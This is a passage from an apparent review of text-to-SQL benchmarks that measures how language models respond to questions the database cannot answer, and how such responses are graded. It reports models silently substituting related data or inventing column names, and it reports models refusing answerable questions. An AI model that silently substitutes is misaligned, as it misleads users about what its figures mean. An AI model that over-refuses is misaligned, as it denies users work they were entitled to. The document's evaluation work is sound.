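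The researchers took the 500 questions in the small version of BIRD and split each one's reference query into a series of simpler queries that run on their own. In a shop's database, such a series might begin with the average order, then restrict it to French customers, then to last month. Including the originals, this gave 1,384 queries, and GPT-4o-mini wrote a question for each. Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic then wrote their own queries to answer every question, and a program compared these with the schema and the reference queries.

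The program sorted errors into six categories that Qu and colleagues had introduced in 2024. Three of them concern the database's structure and contents, and three concern the logic of the query:

- Schema contradiction is a query that conflicts with the structure of the database. Qu and colleagues gave it a share of 30%.
- Attribute overanalysis adds unnecessary columns (49%).
- Value misrepresentation uses a plausible value in a format that the database doesn't contain, such as "M" where the column holds "Male" (24%).
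- Join redundancy brings in unnecessary tables (15%).
- Clause abuse adds a clause such as GROUP BY where it doesn't belong (25%).
- Mathematical delusion gets a calculation wrong, for instance by calling a function that doesn't exist (17%).

The shares add up to more than 100% because the categories overlap. Schema contradiction covers more than phantom identifiers, because the program written by Moore and colleagues also flags a real column whose table is missing from the query, and even some kinds of notation.

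For each category, Moore and colleagues estimated two probabilities. Recurrence is the chance that an error of that kind occurs in the final query if one occurred at an earlier step, and emergence is the chance if none did.

Schema contradiction was one of the two most common categories of error, and models that made this mistake in a simple query were relatively likely to repeat it in the final one. In most categories, errors were less likely to appear for the first time in the final query than to carry over from a simple one. Clause abuse was the exception, with a comparatively high chance of first appearing in the final query.

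Most schema errors in final queries can arise after the early steps, even when recurrence is much higher than emergence. Suppose 10 of 100 questions have a schema error at an early step. With a recurrence of 60%, 6 of those will also have one in the final query. With an emergence of 10%, the other 90 questions will add 9 new errors, so 9 of the 15 final errors would be new.

Moore and colleagues also repeated the test with each model able to see its own earlier questions and queries. In most cases recurrence went up and emergence went down, while average execution accuracy barely changed, from 38.3% to 37.6%. One plausible explanation is that once `refund_amount` appears in a conversation, a model may copy it as if it were part of the schema. But a confusing table could also cause the same error at each step without any copying, and Moore and colleagues do not claim a cause.

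Copying would matter because people often ask follow-up questions. If the shop manager gets an error and then asks for the same figure by country, the model might reuse the invented column in its next query. Moore and colleagues did not test this with trap questions, and the models they used, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1-mini, are now old.

### Proposed causes

Researchers have suggested several reasons why models write a query when they should decline. PremiseSQL's plainest prompt is a useful check on these explanations because it contains only the schema, the question, an instruction to generate SQL, and a form in which the model may leave the query empty and give a reason. Models still rarely left the query empty. On a scale from 0 (always writing a full query) to 1 (always withholding it), their average score across all flaw types was 0.18.

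One proposed cause is that models are trained or prompted with examples from datasets such as Spider and BIRD, where every question comes with a query. Dong and colleagues, citing earlier work by Wang and colleagues, attribute poor performance on real questions mainly to a lack of realistic training data. They lacked time to test this by training a model on their own dataset. Examples in the prompt can't be the whole explanation, since the simple prompt used by Lin and colleagues has none, but examples in the training data might still matter.

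DIN-SQL, a leading system in 2023, is built on the assumption that every question has an answer. Its four steps are schema linking, classifying the query, writing it and correcting it, and none of them includes a check for whether the question can be answered. PRACTIQ tested DIN-SQL on conversations in which the assistant had already explained the problem and the user had responded. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the model, about 65% of the final queries were correct in conversations that began with a question about a missing column, against 79% for ordinary answerable questions. The original request may still have misled the model, or the edited databases may just have been harder. The test doesn't show what DIN-SQL would have written in response to the original question.

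Schema linking could itself cause failures if it has to find a column for every phrase. Qu and colleagues do schema linking by having a model draft a rough query and collecting the tables and columns it uses. On the refund question, the draft would probably contain either `amount` or an invented column, and the next stage would build on it. Qu and colleagues warn that linking errors carry forward this way.

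However, the linking step is worth keeping, because removing it lowered their system's execution accuracy on BIRD's development questions from 56.2% to 49.8%. Lin and colleagues also saw the failure when they gave models the schema directly, without a separate linking step.

The required output format may also push a model towards writing SQL. Moore and colleagues told models to return only SQL beginning with SELECT, so a model that followed the instruction could not decline. This was reasonable for their answerable questions, but the same prompt in a business tool would force a wrong answer to every question about a missing table or column.

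Allowing an empty query is not enough to fix this, since the score was still only 0.18. Lin and colleagues got a much larger effect, raising the average score to 0.64, with a prompt that warned of possible errors and told the model to assess the question first. Many models can therefore detect flaws that they otherwise leave unreported, which suggests that they treat a plain request for SQL as an instruction to produce some query. This prompt also added a field for whether the question was valid, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the warning and how much from having to fill in the field.

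Finally, Mishra and colleagues think that invented names such as `ORDERS_SUMMARY` reflect naming conventions the model absorbed during training. This is plausible and fits the way models guess "M" for a column that holds "Male", but the researchers ran no experiment to test it. Naming habits might explain why a model writes `refund_amount` rather than `money_back`, but they don't explain why it writes a query instead of reporting that the column is missing.

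## How a response is graded

A trap question has no correct query to compare with the model's, so graders need other evidence that a response is wrong. The simplest graders check the query against the database, while others use a language model to read the whole response. Their results differ most on substitutions, which are the responses most likely to mislead a user.

### What the database can catch

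A program can extract every table and column name from a query and look each one up in the catalog, or it can run the query and check for an error. Both methods catch most nonexistent names, use little compute, and give the same result every time.

Neither check detects a substitution or a dropped condition. If errors were the only measure, a model that stopped inventing `refund_amount` and started averaging `amount` instead would seem to have improved.

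A grader can avoid this by checking only whether the model wrote a query, since any query for a trap question is wrong. Lee and colleagues grade TrustSQL's infeasible questions this way. The method works if the questions really are infeasible, but it counts an error message, a misleading figure and a figure with a clear warning as the same mistake.

### Invented names that still run

Some queries run even though they contain a phantom identifier. One way this happens is specific to SQLite, a small database engine that Lin and colleagues use to run PremiseSQL's control queries. In standard SQL, double quotes mark a name and single quotes mark text. According to SQLite's documentation, however, the engine treats a double-quoted string as text if it doesn't match any valid name. Suppose a model writes this for the refund question:

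```
SELECT AVG("refund_amount") FROM orders
```

SQLite finds no column with that name, so it treats "refund_amount" as text and averages one copy of it per order. According to SQLite's page on aggregate functions, `avg()` counts text that doesn't look like a number as 0, so the result is 0, and the manager may conclude that the shop paid no refunds. Without the quotation marks, the same query would fail with an error.

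SQLite's documentation describes this behaviour as a "misfeature", and a comment in its source code includes the words "I now sorely regret putting in this hack". It can be switched off, but evaluators shouldn't assume that it is. The documentation listed it as off by default in SQLite's command-line program from version 3.41.0, but Binns (2023) reported in a SQLite forum post, *Double quoted string doc wrt shell wrong*, that it was still on in version 3.43.0. John (2022), a developer writing to a Python mailing list, described tests that should have failed but passed because of this behaviour. A benchmark that identifies phantoms only by their error messages could miss them in the same way.

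An invented column can also go unnoticed in a nested query. Suppose the manager asks which orders customers complained about, and the model wrongly assumes that `customers` stores the number of the order behind each complaint:

```
SELECT * FROM orders
WHERE order_id IN (SELECT order_id FROM customers)
```

The `customers` table has no `order_id` column. But SQL generally lets a nested query use columns from the query around it, so the database should take `order_id` from `orders` instead. The condition then compares each order's number with itself and is true for every order, as long as the shop has at least one customer. The manager gets a list of all the shop's orders, presented as the ones with complaints.

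Writing `customers.order_id` in the nested query would restrict the lookup to `customers` and produce an error. A catalog check that only tests whether a name exists somewhere in the schema would miss the problem, because `order_id` is a real column in another table. The check has to determine which table the column was supposed to come from. Evaluators can run a similar query on their own database to see how it behaves.

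### Grading the control questions

Control questions do have reference queries, so graders can use execution accuracy, but they still have to decide how closely the results must match. For ABISS, Sullutrone and colleagues ignore row order, column order and column names, and accept extra columns that don't change the answer. They count a query as wrong if it differs from the reference in whether it includes missing values.

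Lin and colleagues mainly use two simpler measures. Generation is the share of control questions for which the model writes any query, and validity is the share it explicitly marks as valid. Both come straight from the fields of the model's response, so they need no judge. Validity can be measured only when the prompt asks the model to say whether the question is valid.

The two measures can give different results. On the control question about the most common first name, LLaMA 4 Maverick called the question ambiguous and then wrote a usable query. This response counts for generation but not for validity. The query's result alone would have served a user well, but the explanation would have given anyone who read it a needless reason to distrust that result.

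The generation score measures how often a model writes a query instead of refusing, whether or not the query is correct. To check correctness, Lin and colleagues also ran the models' queries for the 1,726 control questions whose reference queries gave a reliable result. With the plain prompt, the models wrote a query 98.7% of the time, but only 71.3% of all their responses were correct.

The measure does detect false refusals, which is its main purpose. With the prompt that asserted a flaw in every question, the share of questions for which models wrote a query fell to 52.4%, and execution accuracy fell to 39.9%. The share of written queries that were correct rose slightly, from 72.2% to 76.2%, so accuracy fell because the models answered fewer questions, not because their queries were worse.

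### Judging responses to trap questions

To tell a silent substitution from an admitted gap, a grader has to read the explanation as well as the SQL. Lin and colleagues use two LLM judges, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and average their scores. Each judge receives the question, the schema, the response and the type of flaw that the question contains. It then gives three scores:

| Measure | Score | What it means |
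|---|---|---|
| SQL behaviour | 0 | The model writes a complete query |
| | 1 | The model partly abstains, or its SQL is invalid |
| | 2 | The model abstains completely |
| Detection | 0 or 1 | Whether the model recognizes that the question is flawed |
| Type identification | 0 or 1 | Whether the model identifies the right kind of flaw |

A response that scores 0 for detection automatically scores 0 for type identification. The model doesn't have to use the benchmark's name for the flaw, as long as its reasoning describes the right problem.

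The three responses about Mrs. Monahan's serious allergies show how the scores combine. Claude Sonnet 4.6 relied on a keyword search and scored 0 on everything. ChatGLM-5.1 declined, explained why, and got full marks. GPT-5.4 noted the missing field but counted all her allergies, so it scored 1 for detection, 1 for type identification and 0 for SQL behaviour.

The right score for a phantom identifier is less clear. The query with `refund_amount` is complete, which suggests a 0, but it is also invalid, and the rubric lists invalid SQL under 1. However, the one full grading prompt that Lin and colleagues publish, for ambiguous questions, describes a 1 only as partly abstaining while still generating SQL. If the prompts for missing columns use the same wording, a judge could reasonably give either score. The average for SQL behaviour therefore can't show how many queries would have failed and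 how many would have returned a wrong figure.

The published prompt also states that every question in the dataset is flawed. This makes grading more consistent, but it leaves the judge no way to flag a question that is answerable, and some of the withheld-schema questions may be.

PremiseSQL's judges are told what kind of flaw to look for, which also makes their task much easier than checking live queries. Lee and colleagues tested a system in which GPT-4o, without that information, checked each question before the SQL was written and checked the query afterwards. Neither check stopped the system from answering a question about attendance *capacity*, for which there was no column, with average attendance.

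### How far the judges agree

Lin and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two graders agree no more often than expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. They compared the judges with each other on all the responses to flawed questions. Two graduate students who knew SQL also graded a sample of 2,160 responses, half from DeepSeek V3.2 and half from GPT-5.4.

| Graders compared | SQL behaviour | Detection | Type identification |
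|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and the two people (average) | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| GPT-5.4 and the two people (average) | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| The two people | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.88 |

The judges agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. Agreement is highest on SQL behaviour, probably because a grader can usually score it by checking whether the SQL field is empty. Type identification requires more interpretation, and GPT-5.4 is noticeably weaker at it.

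These figures combine all nine types of flaw, so agreement on missing columns alone could be higher or lower. The people also used the same rubric as the judges, so their agreement shows that different graders apply it consistently. The rubric could still give a useful response too little credit.

Both judges are also among the 16 models tested, so each graded its own responses. To check for favouritism, Lin and colleagues rescored each of these two models using only the other judge. The averages across all 16 models changed by less than 0.001. They then had Claude alone grade every OpenAI model and GPT-5.4 alone grade every Claude model. No average changed by more than 0.0016, and the same models came first.

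GPT-5.4 scored detection more generously than Claude did when the two judged their own and each other's responses. With the plain prompt, GPT-5.4's responses averaged 0.261 across the two judges and got 0.240 from Claude, so GPT-5.4 must have given itself 0.282. Claude Opus 4.6's responses got 0.296 from GPT-5.4 and 0.266 from Claude itself. GPT-5.4 was only slightly more generous with its own work, so the gap reflects a difference in strictness more than favouritism. A gap of 0.03 or 0.04 is large enough to matter when two studies use different judges.

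### Grading the explanation

A model can decline for the wrong reason. When asked about refunds, it might reply that the database has no order dates, which is false and would send the manager to look for the wrong thing. ABISS checks for this with a measure called feedback accuracy. Sullutrone and colleagues store an explanation of what is missing with each unanswerable question, and three language models vote on whether the system's explanation matches it.

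Feedback accuracy in ABISS is stricter than type identification in PremiseSQL, at least for missing columns. A model that says a column is missing but names the wrong one has identified the right type of flaw. It should still fail in ABISS, because the stored explanation names the column that is actually missing.

Two other ABISS measures assess only the diagnosis. Recognition measures whether the system correctly labels the question as answerable, ambiguous or unanswerable, and classification measures whether it picks the exact subcategory out of 13. A system that mistakes a missing link for a missing column would pass on recognition but fail on classification. For ambiguous questions, another measure records how often the system stops asking and gives a final response once the user has supplied the relevant information.

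ABISS also grades a conversation rather than a single reply. The system can ask up to three clarifying questions before it must produce a query or an explanation. If the user's original question is unanswerable, the simulated user responds to clarifying questions with a refusal that gives no useful information. A system that first asks "What do you mean by a refund?" can therefore still get full marks if it then explains that the data is missing.

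Sullutrone and colleagues count SQL written for an unanswerable question as a failure under execution accuracy, but they don't specify whether it also counts against feedback accuracy. If a system receives 20 unanswerable questions, writes SQL for 15 and correctly explains the other 5, its feedback accuracy on these questions could be either 25% or 100%. Anyone comparing systems should therefore look at both measures together.

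Because of the errors that experts found in the stored explanations, a system can lose marks even when it gives the right reason. The three models that vote on the explanations also generated the dataset and are among the eight systems tested. Sullutrone and colleagues had experts audit the simulated user's replies, but they report no similar check on the feedback grades and no test, like the one for PremiseSQL, of whether the models favour their own answers.

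### Should a disclosed substitution count as a failure?

The table below applies the published rules to five possible responses to the refund question.

| Response | When run | PremiseSQL: SQL behaviour | PremiseSQL: detection | ABISS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declines and says refunds are missing | No query | 2 | 1 | Correct explanation |
| Declines without a reason | No query | 2 | 0 | Incorrect explanation |
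| Uses `refund_amount` | Error | 0 or 1 | 0 | Failed query |
| Averages cancelled orders silently | Wrong figure | 0 | 0 | Failed query |
| Averages cancelled orders and says so | Figure with a caveat | 0 | 1 | Failed query |

The two substitutions get the same score for SQL behaviour, although only one deceives the manager. The disclosed substitution also scores lower on this measure than a bare refusal, which tells her nothing. Lin and colleagues say they aim to discourage "misleading SQL", but the rubric penalizes any complete query, whether or not the accompanying explanation would mislead anyone.

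There are good reasons to be this strict. An application may show only the result, and a manager who sees the caveat may copy the figure into a report without it. A column label such as `likely_tweets` can also mislead readers despite the caveat. If graders gave credit for caveats, models could learn to add one to every answer. The control questions would reveal this, but only if evaluators reported validity as well as generation.

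The case against failing this response is that a helpful colleague would often give a similar one. Someone who knew the shop's database might say, "We don't record refunds, but cancelled orders averaged €60." If the manager only wants a rough idea, this answer is more useful than a refusal. A rubric that fails it would push developers towards systems that withhold useful figures.

A model can satisfy both sides by offering the substitute before running it. It could explain that refunds are missing from the database and ask whether the average value of cancelled orders would help. That response contains no SQL, so it should get full marks in PremiseSQL. The manager still learns what is available, though she has to send one more message. The extra step is clearly worth it for a doctor asking about allergies, but an analyst exploring sales data might find it tiresome.

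Evaluators who want to give disclosed substitutions some credit could award the middle score for SQL behaviour, but only if the caveat appears next to the figure and the query labels the result accurately, for example as `avg_cancelled_order` rather than `avg_refund`. Until then, readers can still tell disclosed substitutions from undisclosed ones if they check PremiseSQL's detection score as well as its SQL behaviour score.

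### Putting a price on wrong answers

Separate measures are informative, but a company choosing a system has to weigh useful answers against wrong ones. Lee and colleagues combine them in a reliability score. Each question earns points as follows:

- +1 for a correct query on an answerable question, or for abstaining on an infeasible one.
- 0 for abstaining on an answerable question.
- −c for a wrong query on an answerable question, or for any query on an infeasible one.

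The final score is the average over all questions. The penalty c is the number of correct responses needed to make up for one wrong query. If R is the number of correct queries, T the number of trap questions declined, W the number of wrong queries and N the total number of questions, then:

score = (R + T − cW) / N

Suppose a test has 80 answerable questions and 20 trap questions. Model A always writes a query, and it gets 64 of the answerable questions right and the other 16 wrong, along with all 20 traps. Model B gets 60 right and 8 wrong, declines 12, and catches 18 of the 20 traps. Model C, which is much more cautious, gets 40 right and 1 wrong, declines 39, and catches every trap.

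| System | Correct queries | Traps caught | Wrong queries | c = 0 | c = 1 | c = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 64 | 0 | 36 | 64% | 28% | −296% |
| Model B | 60 | 18 | 10 | 78% | 68% | −22% |
| Model C | 40 | 20 | 1 | 60% | 59% | 50% |
| Refuse everything | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |

On an ordinary benchmark with only the 80 answerable questions, model A would rank first with 80% execution accuracy, followed by B with 75% and C with 50%. Adding trap questions puts B ahead of A at every value of c, because B earns more points and makes fewer mistakes.

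B scores higher than C when the penalty c is below 2, and C scores higher when it is above 2. So on the same test results, a company that would accept one wrong figure in exchange for one extra correct answer should choose B, while a company that would need ten extra correct answers to make up for a wrong figure should choose C. It makes sense to set c before seeing the scores, so that no one can pick the value that favours the system they already prefer.

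Lee and colleagues suggest a lenient penalty for experimental uses and a severe one for settings such as hospitals. They report results for c = 0, c = 10 and c = N. At c = N, a single mistake makes the score negative even if every other response is correct. This is useful for testing whether a model is nearly perfect, but the penalty also grows with the size of the test. TrustSQL has 1,868 test questions about hospital records and 952 about flights, so the same error rate lowers the score roughly twice as much on the hospital questions.

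They also consider a system deployable if its score is above 0, because its benefits then outweigh its harms. That threshold is too low for a test with many traps. At c = 7, model B scores 8%, which is above 0 but below the 20% for refusing everything. A system that refuses everything always scores the share of trap questions in the test, so that share is a better minimum. In TrustSQL it is 50%. One extremely safe but useless system that Lee and colleagues tested on the Spider questions wrote a single correct query, declined everything else and scored 50.1% at every penalty.

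The share of traps affects other comparisons too. If half of the questions were traps, as in TrustSQL, model A's score at c = 1 would fall from 28% to −20% without any change in its behaviour. A company that knows roughly how often its users ask for missing data can score answerable and trap questions separately, then weight the two scores to match that rate.

A single penalty also treats all wrong queries as equally harmful. A query that fails because `refund_amount` does not exist receives the same penalty as one that returns a false average, although the manager can see that the first has failed. A disclosed substitution also receives that penalty. A refusal earns its point even if the explanation is wrong. Evaluators could reduce the penalty for queries that fail to run, since the database identifies most of them automatically. To reduce it for disclosed substitutions, they would also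 need a judge to read the explanations, which TrustSQL's score does not otherwise require.

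## How often current models admit the gap

Current models point out a flaw in the question about a third of the time when given only a schema, the question and a request for SQL. When the prompt warns that the question may contain errors, they do so about two thirds of the time, but they also refuse more answerable questions. Lin and colleagues (October 2026) measured these rates by giving 16 models PremiseSQL's 1,800 flawed questions and the 1,800 originals under three prompts, which produced 172,800 responses.

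### What changes with the prompt

The three prompts differ in what they tell the model about the question:

- The plain prompt only asks for SQL.
- The warning prompt adds that the question may contain errors and that the model must assess its validity before answering.
- The assertion prompt states that the question is logically flawed. This is true of the flawed questions and false of the originals.

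The warning and assertion prompts also have a field where the model marks the question as valid or invalid. The table gives averages over the 16 models. An abstention score of 1 would mean the models always withheld the query.

| Prompt | Flaws noticed | Right kind of flaw identified | Abstention score on flawed questions | Originals: query written | Originals: marked valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
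| Plain | 31.9% | 31.1% | 0.177 | 98.8% | no such field |
| Warning | 67.2% | 61.9% | 0.635 | 90.3% | 82.6% |
| Assertion | 93.1% | 79.0% | 0.936 | 52.3% | 32.1% |

With the plain prompt, models almost never refuse an original question, but they also answer most of the flawed ones. In some of those answers, the model admits the flaw. Models notice a flaw and still write SQL for at least about 14% of all flawed questions, a minimum calculated by subtracting the abstention score from the share of flaws noticed. With the warning prompt, this minimum falls to about 4%, even though models notice twice as many flaws. Asking for a verdict on the question seems to make models more likely to act on the flaws they notice.

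With the assertion prompt, a model can detect 93% of the flaws simply by accepting the prompt's claim that a question is flawed, but this also leads it to reject good questions. The models marked only about a third of the original, unflawed questions as valid.

They also wrote queries for only about half of the originals. Some models may have left the SQL field empty because the assertion prompt, as Lin and colleagues print it, includes an instruction to explain the problem but none to generate SQL. That omission doesn't explain why they marked so many good questions as invalid.

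The warning prompt is therefore the best guide to what models can detect, and the plain prompt shows how models behave when a company's developers don't mention possible flaws.

Even the warning prompt would raise many false alarms in ordinary use. Half of the test questions are flawed, and four in five "invalid" verdicts under this prompt were correct. If only one question in ten were flawed and the error rates stayed the same, 1,000 questions would produce about 70 correct "invalid" verdicts and 157 false ones, so more than two thirds of those verdicts would be wrong. Models sometimes call a question invalid and answer it anyway, but on these figures they would still withhold a query for nearly 90 of the 900 good questions.

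### The best model depends on the prompt

The results behind these averages vary widely between models. This table gives the share of flaws each model noticed, followed by the share of originals for which it wrote a query.

| Model | Plain prompt | Warning prompt | Assertion prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 49.2% / 98.4% | 67.3% / 96.9% | 85.3% / 78.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 41.7% / 100% | 71.7% / 95.5% | 93.2% / 35.2% |
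| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 27.2% / 100% | 70.6% / 99.5% | 92.3% / 94.1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 31.5% / 99.2% | 72.3% / 73.7% | 96.8% / 0.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 42.2% / 93.8% | 89.8% / 45.5% | 97.8% / 14.9% |

Claude Opus 5.5 detects the most flaws without any hint, though it still misses just over half. Under the warning prompt, it detected a flaw but still wrote some SQL for at least 16% of the flawed questions. For example, when asked "What are all the titles?" about a database with song titles and album titles, it pointed out that the question was ambiguous and then returned both lists together. A user might well be happy with that, but writing SQL despite a flaw is riskier when the missing item is a column and the query has to use something else.

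Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview caught 27% of flaws without a warning and 71% with one. When warned, it still wrote a query for all but about 9 of the 1,800 originals and marked 99% of them as valid. No other model in the table improved as much while giving so few false verdicts. In the example of 1,000 questions, Gemini would give about 9 false verdicts, compared with 157 for the average model.

DeepSeek V3.2 has the highest detection rate under the warning prompt and would rank first in an evaluation without control questions. But it also refuses more than half of the original questions, which serve as the controls.

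Qwen3.5-397B responded most extremely to the assertion prompt, writing queries for only about 7 of the 1,800 originals. Under the plain prompt, by contrast, it mentioned the flaw in 31.5% of cases but had an abstention score of only 0.054, so it mentioned a flaw and wrote SQL anyway for at least a quarter of the flawed questions. An application that displayed the model's reasons as well as its results would have given users a chance to see those admissions.

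LLaMA 4 Maverick responded differently to the assertion prompt. It wrote a query for 97.4% of the original questions but marked only 36.3% of them as valid, so it often marked good questions as flawed and answered them anyway.

### How often models notice missing data

These averages cover nine types of flaw, so none is a rate for missing columns alone. Two of the types, ambiguity and unclear intent, lower the averages considerably. Results vary widely among the types most relevant here. The figures below are for the warning prompt because Lin and colleagues publish a breakdown by type only for that prompt.

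| Type of flaw | Flaws noticed (95% interval) | Right kind of flaw identified |
|---|---|---|
| Question-schema contradiction | 92.3% (89.6–94.7) | 91.5% |
| Semantic gap | 75.7% (72.0–79.2) | 72.6% |
| Withheld schema | 58.6% (56.1–61.2) | 47.4% |
| Ambiguity | 24.2% (20.9–27.6) | 13.8% |
| Unclear intent | 19.3% (17.0–21.8) | 13.1% |

If ambiguous questions and questions with unclear intent were excluded, the average for the warning prompt would rise from 67% to 80%. Models may also do better on missing columns than the plain prompt's 31.9% suggests, but the published figures are not enough to confirm this.

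A warned model nearly always detects the gap when a question explicitly asks for something the schema lacks, such as an actor's email address. Semantic gaps are harder to detect because the schema contains something related to the missing concept, such as the allergy descriptions for the question about serious allergies.

The low figure for withheld schemas is more surprising, since these questions also need tables or columns that the model isn't given. One likely reason is that the question may never mention the missing part. If `customer_id` is deleted from the shop's `orders` table, the schema still has orders, amounts, customers and countries, so every noun in the request for the average order from French customers has a match. The model finds the gap only when it tries to connect the two tables, whereas for the email address it only has to look for a column.

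The scores for identifying the flaw fit this explanation. When models noticed something wrong with a withheld-schema question, they described the wrong problem about a fifth of the time. They almost never made this mistake when the question contradicted the schema.

Some of the difference probably also comes from withheld-schema questions that can still be answered, since nobody reviewed that set. If models flagged 92.3% of the real gaps in this set, the same rate as for contradictions, and never flagged an answerable question, then 73 of the 200 questions would have to be answerable to account for the whole drop to 58.6%. That seems like a lot, given that the deletion removed 30% of what the reference query needed.

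The larger BIRD databases, which supply 136 of the 200 withheld-schema questions, may also lower the figure, as may tables that models have memorized. Given these differences, the two figures are better read as a range. A warned model probably detects a missing column about nine times in ten when the question explicitly asks for it, and detects a missing piece considerably less often when the question doesn't name it.

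### Refusing questions that have an answer

False refusals often come from applying a sensible rule too literally. Two of PremiseSQL's original questions show how.

Claude Opus 5.5 declined to answer "When did Roma host the Olympic Games?" because Roma was not in the few rows of the city table it had seen.

Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro also found no Roma in the few rows it had, but it wrote the query anyway and added that the result would be empty. Opus instead treated the unseen value as if it were a missing column. Doubao's prediction was no better founded than Opus's, because it came from the same rows, but running the query would correct a mistake. If Roma is in the table, the user gets the year, and if it isn't, she gets an accurate empty result.

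The other question is "What is the most common first name?", which DeepSeek V3.2 refused under the warning prompt because the database has a column only for full names. The first names can still be extracted from that column. To avoid this mistake, a model has to check whether it can derive the answer from the existing columns, not just whether one of them has the right name. This is difficult because deriving answers also leads to substitutions. No simple rule separates a reasonable derivation, such as splitting a name at the first space, from an unreasonable one, such as searching allergy descriptions for the word "severe".

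Under the assertion prompt, models reject even simpler questions. One original asks how many tweets people posted on Wednesday, and the table has a column called `Weekday`. Qwen3.5-397B declined because the schema didn't show whether the column holds full names or abbreviations. A filter with the wrong spelling would return zero, but anyone with access to the database can check which form the column uses. DeepSeek V3.2, which rejected most originals under this prompt, judged this one valid and wrote the correct query.

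BIRD contains annotation errors, so some refusals counted as false may be justified objections to vague or faulty original questions. This might explain some of the 9.7% of originals that models left unanswered under the warning prompt, but it can't explain the jump to 47.7% under the assertion prompt, which used the same questions.

### Recognizing a problem and diagnosing it

Users need to know what data is missing, but models are worse at identifying this than at detecting that a question has a problem. Sullutrone and colleagues tested eight open models with 7 billion to 122 billion parameters on ABISS. The models reliably recognized that a question had a problem but struggled to identify its subcategory.

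Two of the subcategories cover missing schema elements, one for entities and attributes and the other for relationships. If a model confuses the two, a student might get the answer that the university database has no professors, when it lacks only the teaching assignments.

Confusing a missing column with missing external knowledge would be worse, because the user could go looking for information that doesn't help. She can explain how to convert numerical grades to letter grades, but if the database has no table of administrative staff, no explanation from her will add one.

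When Sullutrone and colleagues also gave the models the correct category, execution accuracy and explanations both improved greatly, on the questions built from BIRD and on those built from Spider. Diagnosis is therefore a bottleneck, but the label also gives away part of the answer. A model given the label "missing relationship" no longer has to work out that it shouldn't write SQL, and it already has half of the explanation. It only has to identify which relationship is missing. The gains show the benefit of a perfect diagnosis, which a working system would have to make itself.

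For ambiguous questions, models often failed to write the right query even with the correct category and a helpful reply from the simulated user. An unanswerable question doesn't require a query, so a system that correctly diagnoses a missing column has little left to do.

The instructions probably explain most of the difference between ABISS's finding that models reliably recognize problem questions and PremiseSQL's 31.9%. In ABISS, a system must place each question in a taxonomy that includes unanswerable questions, which is an even stronger hint than the warning prompt. ABISS's filter may also have removed the hardest questions, those with a tempting substitute for the missing table or column. The large gap between recognizing a problem and diagnosing it also depends on the benchmark's design, since ABISS requires the exact subcategory, while PremiseSQL's judges accept any explanation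 that fits the flaw.

### When the model works directly on the files

Many people now give a model a spreadsheet and let it write and run its own code. *TrustDABench* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in this setting, with Python and a command line available. The model explores the files itself and can run several steps before it answers, so the task is not text-to-SQL, but it raises the same problem when a column is missing.

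Shi and colleagues started from answerable tasks and made them unanswerable in seven ways. The largest group, with 396 tasks, is missing fields. For these, they either deleted a necessary column or reworded the question to ask for a related column that didn't exist. A program and a language model checked each task for another way to get the answer, and then human experts voted on whether to accept it. Tasks stayed in the benchmark only if at least 90% of the votes were in favor. This check was more thorough than the one for PremiseSQL's withheld-schema questions.

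A response earns 1 point for a refusal or a request for clarification that gives the right reason, half a point for noticing the problem but offering a substitute, and nothing otherwise. GPT-5.5 had the highest average score across the seven kinds of damage, at 24.2%. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 13.6%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 7.0% and Qwen3.6 27B 6.0%.

These averages understate how well models handle missing columns. Models scored 16.5% overall on tasks with deleted information and 0.5% on tasks with conflicting information. The published counts also allow an estimate for missing fields alone, based on 175 tasks from a benchmark called AIDABench-QA. The eight models gave 1,400 responses to these tasks. About 1,000 of them (71%) contained no valid refusal, and in the rest, nearly three in ten, the model at least partly admitted the gap.

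That is close to the 31.9% for PremiseSQL's plain prompt, but partly by coincidence, since the PremiseSQL figure includes ambiguous questions and doesn't require models to give the right reason. Both studies found that models usually answer anyway when the prompt doesn't warn them. Shi and colleagues also report that prompts that mention possible damage to the data improve scores significantly, especially for stronger models, though they remain low.

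The resulting figure can be far off. One task asks for the average performance score of a company's outsourced staff and the share of high performers. After the builder deleted the column of total scores, a Gemini model searched the workbook and found only four scores for separate aspects of performance. It averaged these because they seemed to use the same scale, and reported a mean of 3.16 with 16% high performers. The deleted column would have given a mean above 3.9 and at least 58% high performers. Nothing in the file supported the model's formula, and a manager who used the result would have underrated the staff.

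Models noticed contradictions much more often in PremiseSQL than in TrustDABench, probably because the conflicts appear in different places. In PremiseSQL, warned models noticed 97% of self-contradictory questions, which made these the easiest flaws to detect. In TrustDABench, models almost never flagged conflicting data. A question about a film released both in 1945 and after 2000 contradicts itself within a sentence, but two incompatible sales figures may be far apart in a file with thousands of rows, and a program that adds them up will run without an error. Similarly, models notice a missing column more often when the question names it than when they have to discover its absence while working.

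These tests generally put one problem in each question, but real users have no reason to limit themselves to one. A manager might ask for refunds to "loyal" customers when the database has no refunds column and doesn't define "loyal". *CLARITY* (Sarwar, Moghimifar and colleagues, 2026) criticizes existing benchmarks for assuming a single source of ambiguity and relying on the user to resolve it. Its framework, developed at Oracle, generates ambiguous and unanswerable questions for conversations in which the user's clarification is incomplete. According to Shi and colleagues, it covers five use cases, each with single-facet and multi-facet questions. A model that asks the manager what "loyal" means and then averages cancelled orders for those customers would still have missed the more serious problem, which is that the refunds column doesn't exist.

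### Newer, larger and reasoning models

Newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic detect more flaws without a hint. Under PremiseSQL's plain prompt, the detection rate rises from 26.1% for GPT-5.4 to 31.2% for GPT-5.6 Luna, 38.6% for GPT-6 Luna and 41.7% for GPT-6.1 Sol. For Claude Opus, it rises from 28.1% in version 4.6 to 49.2% in version 5.5. These increases are far larger than chance variation between questions would produce.

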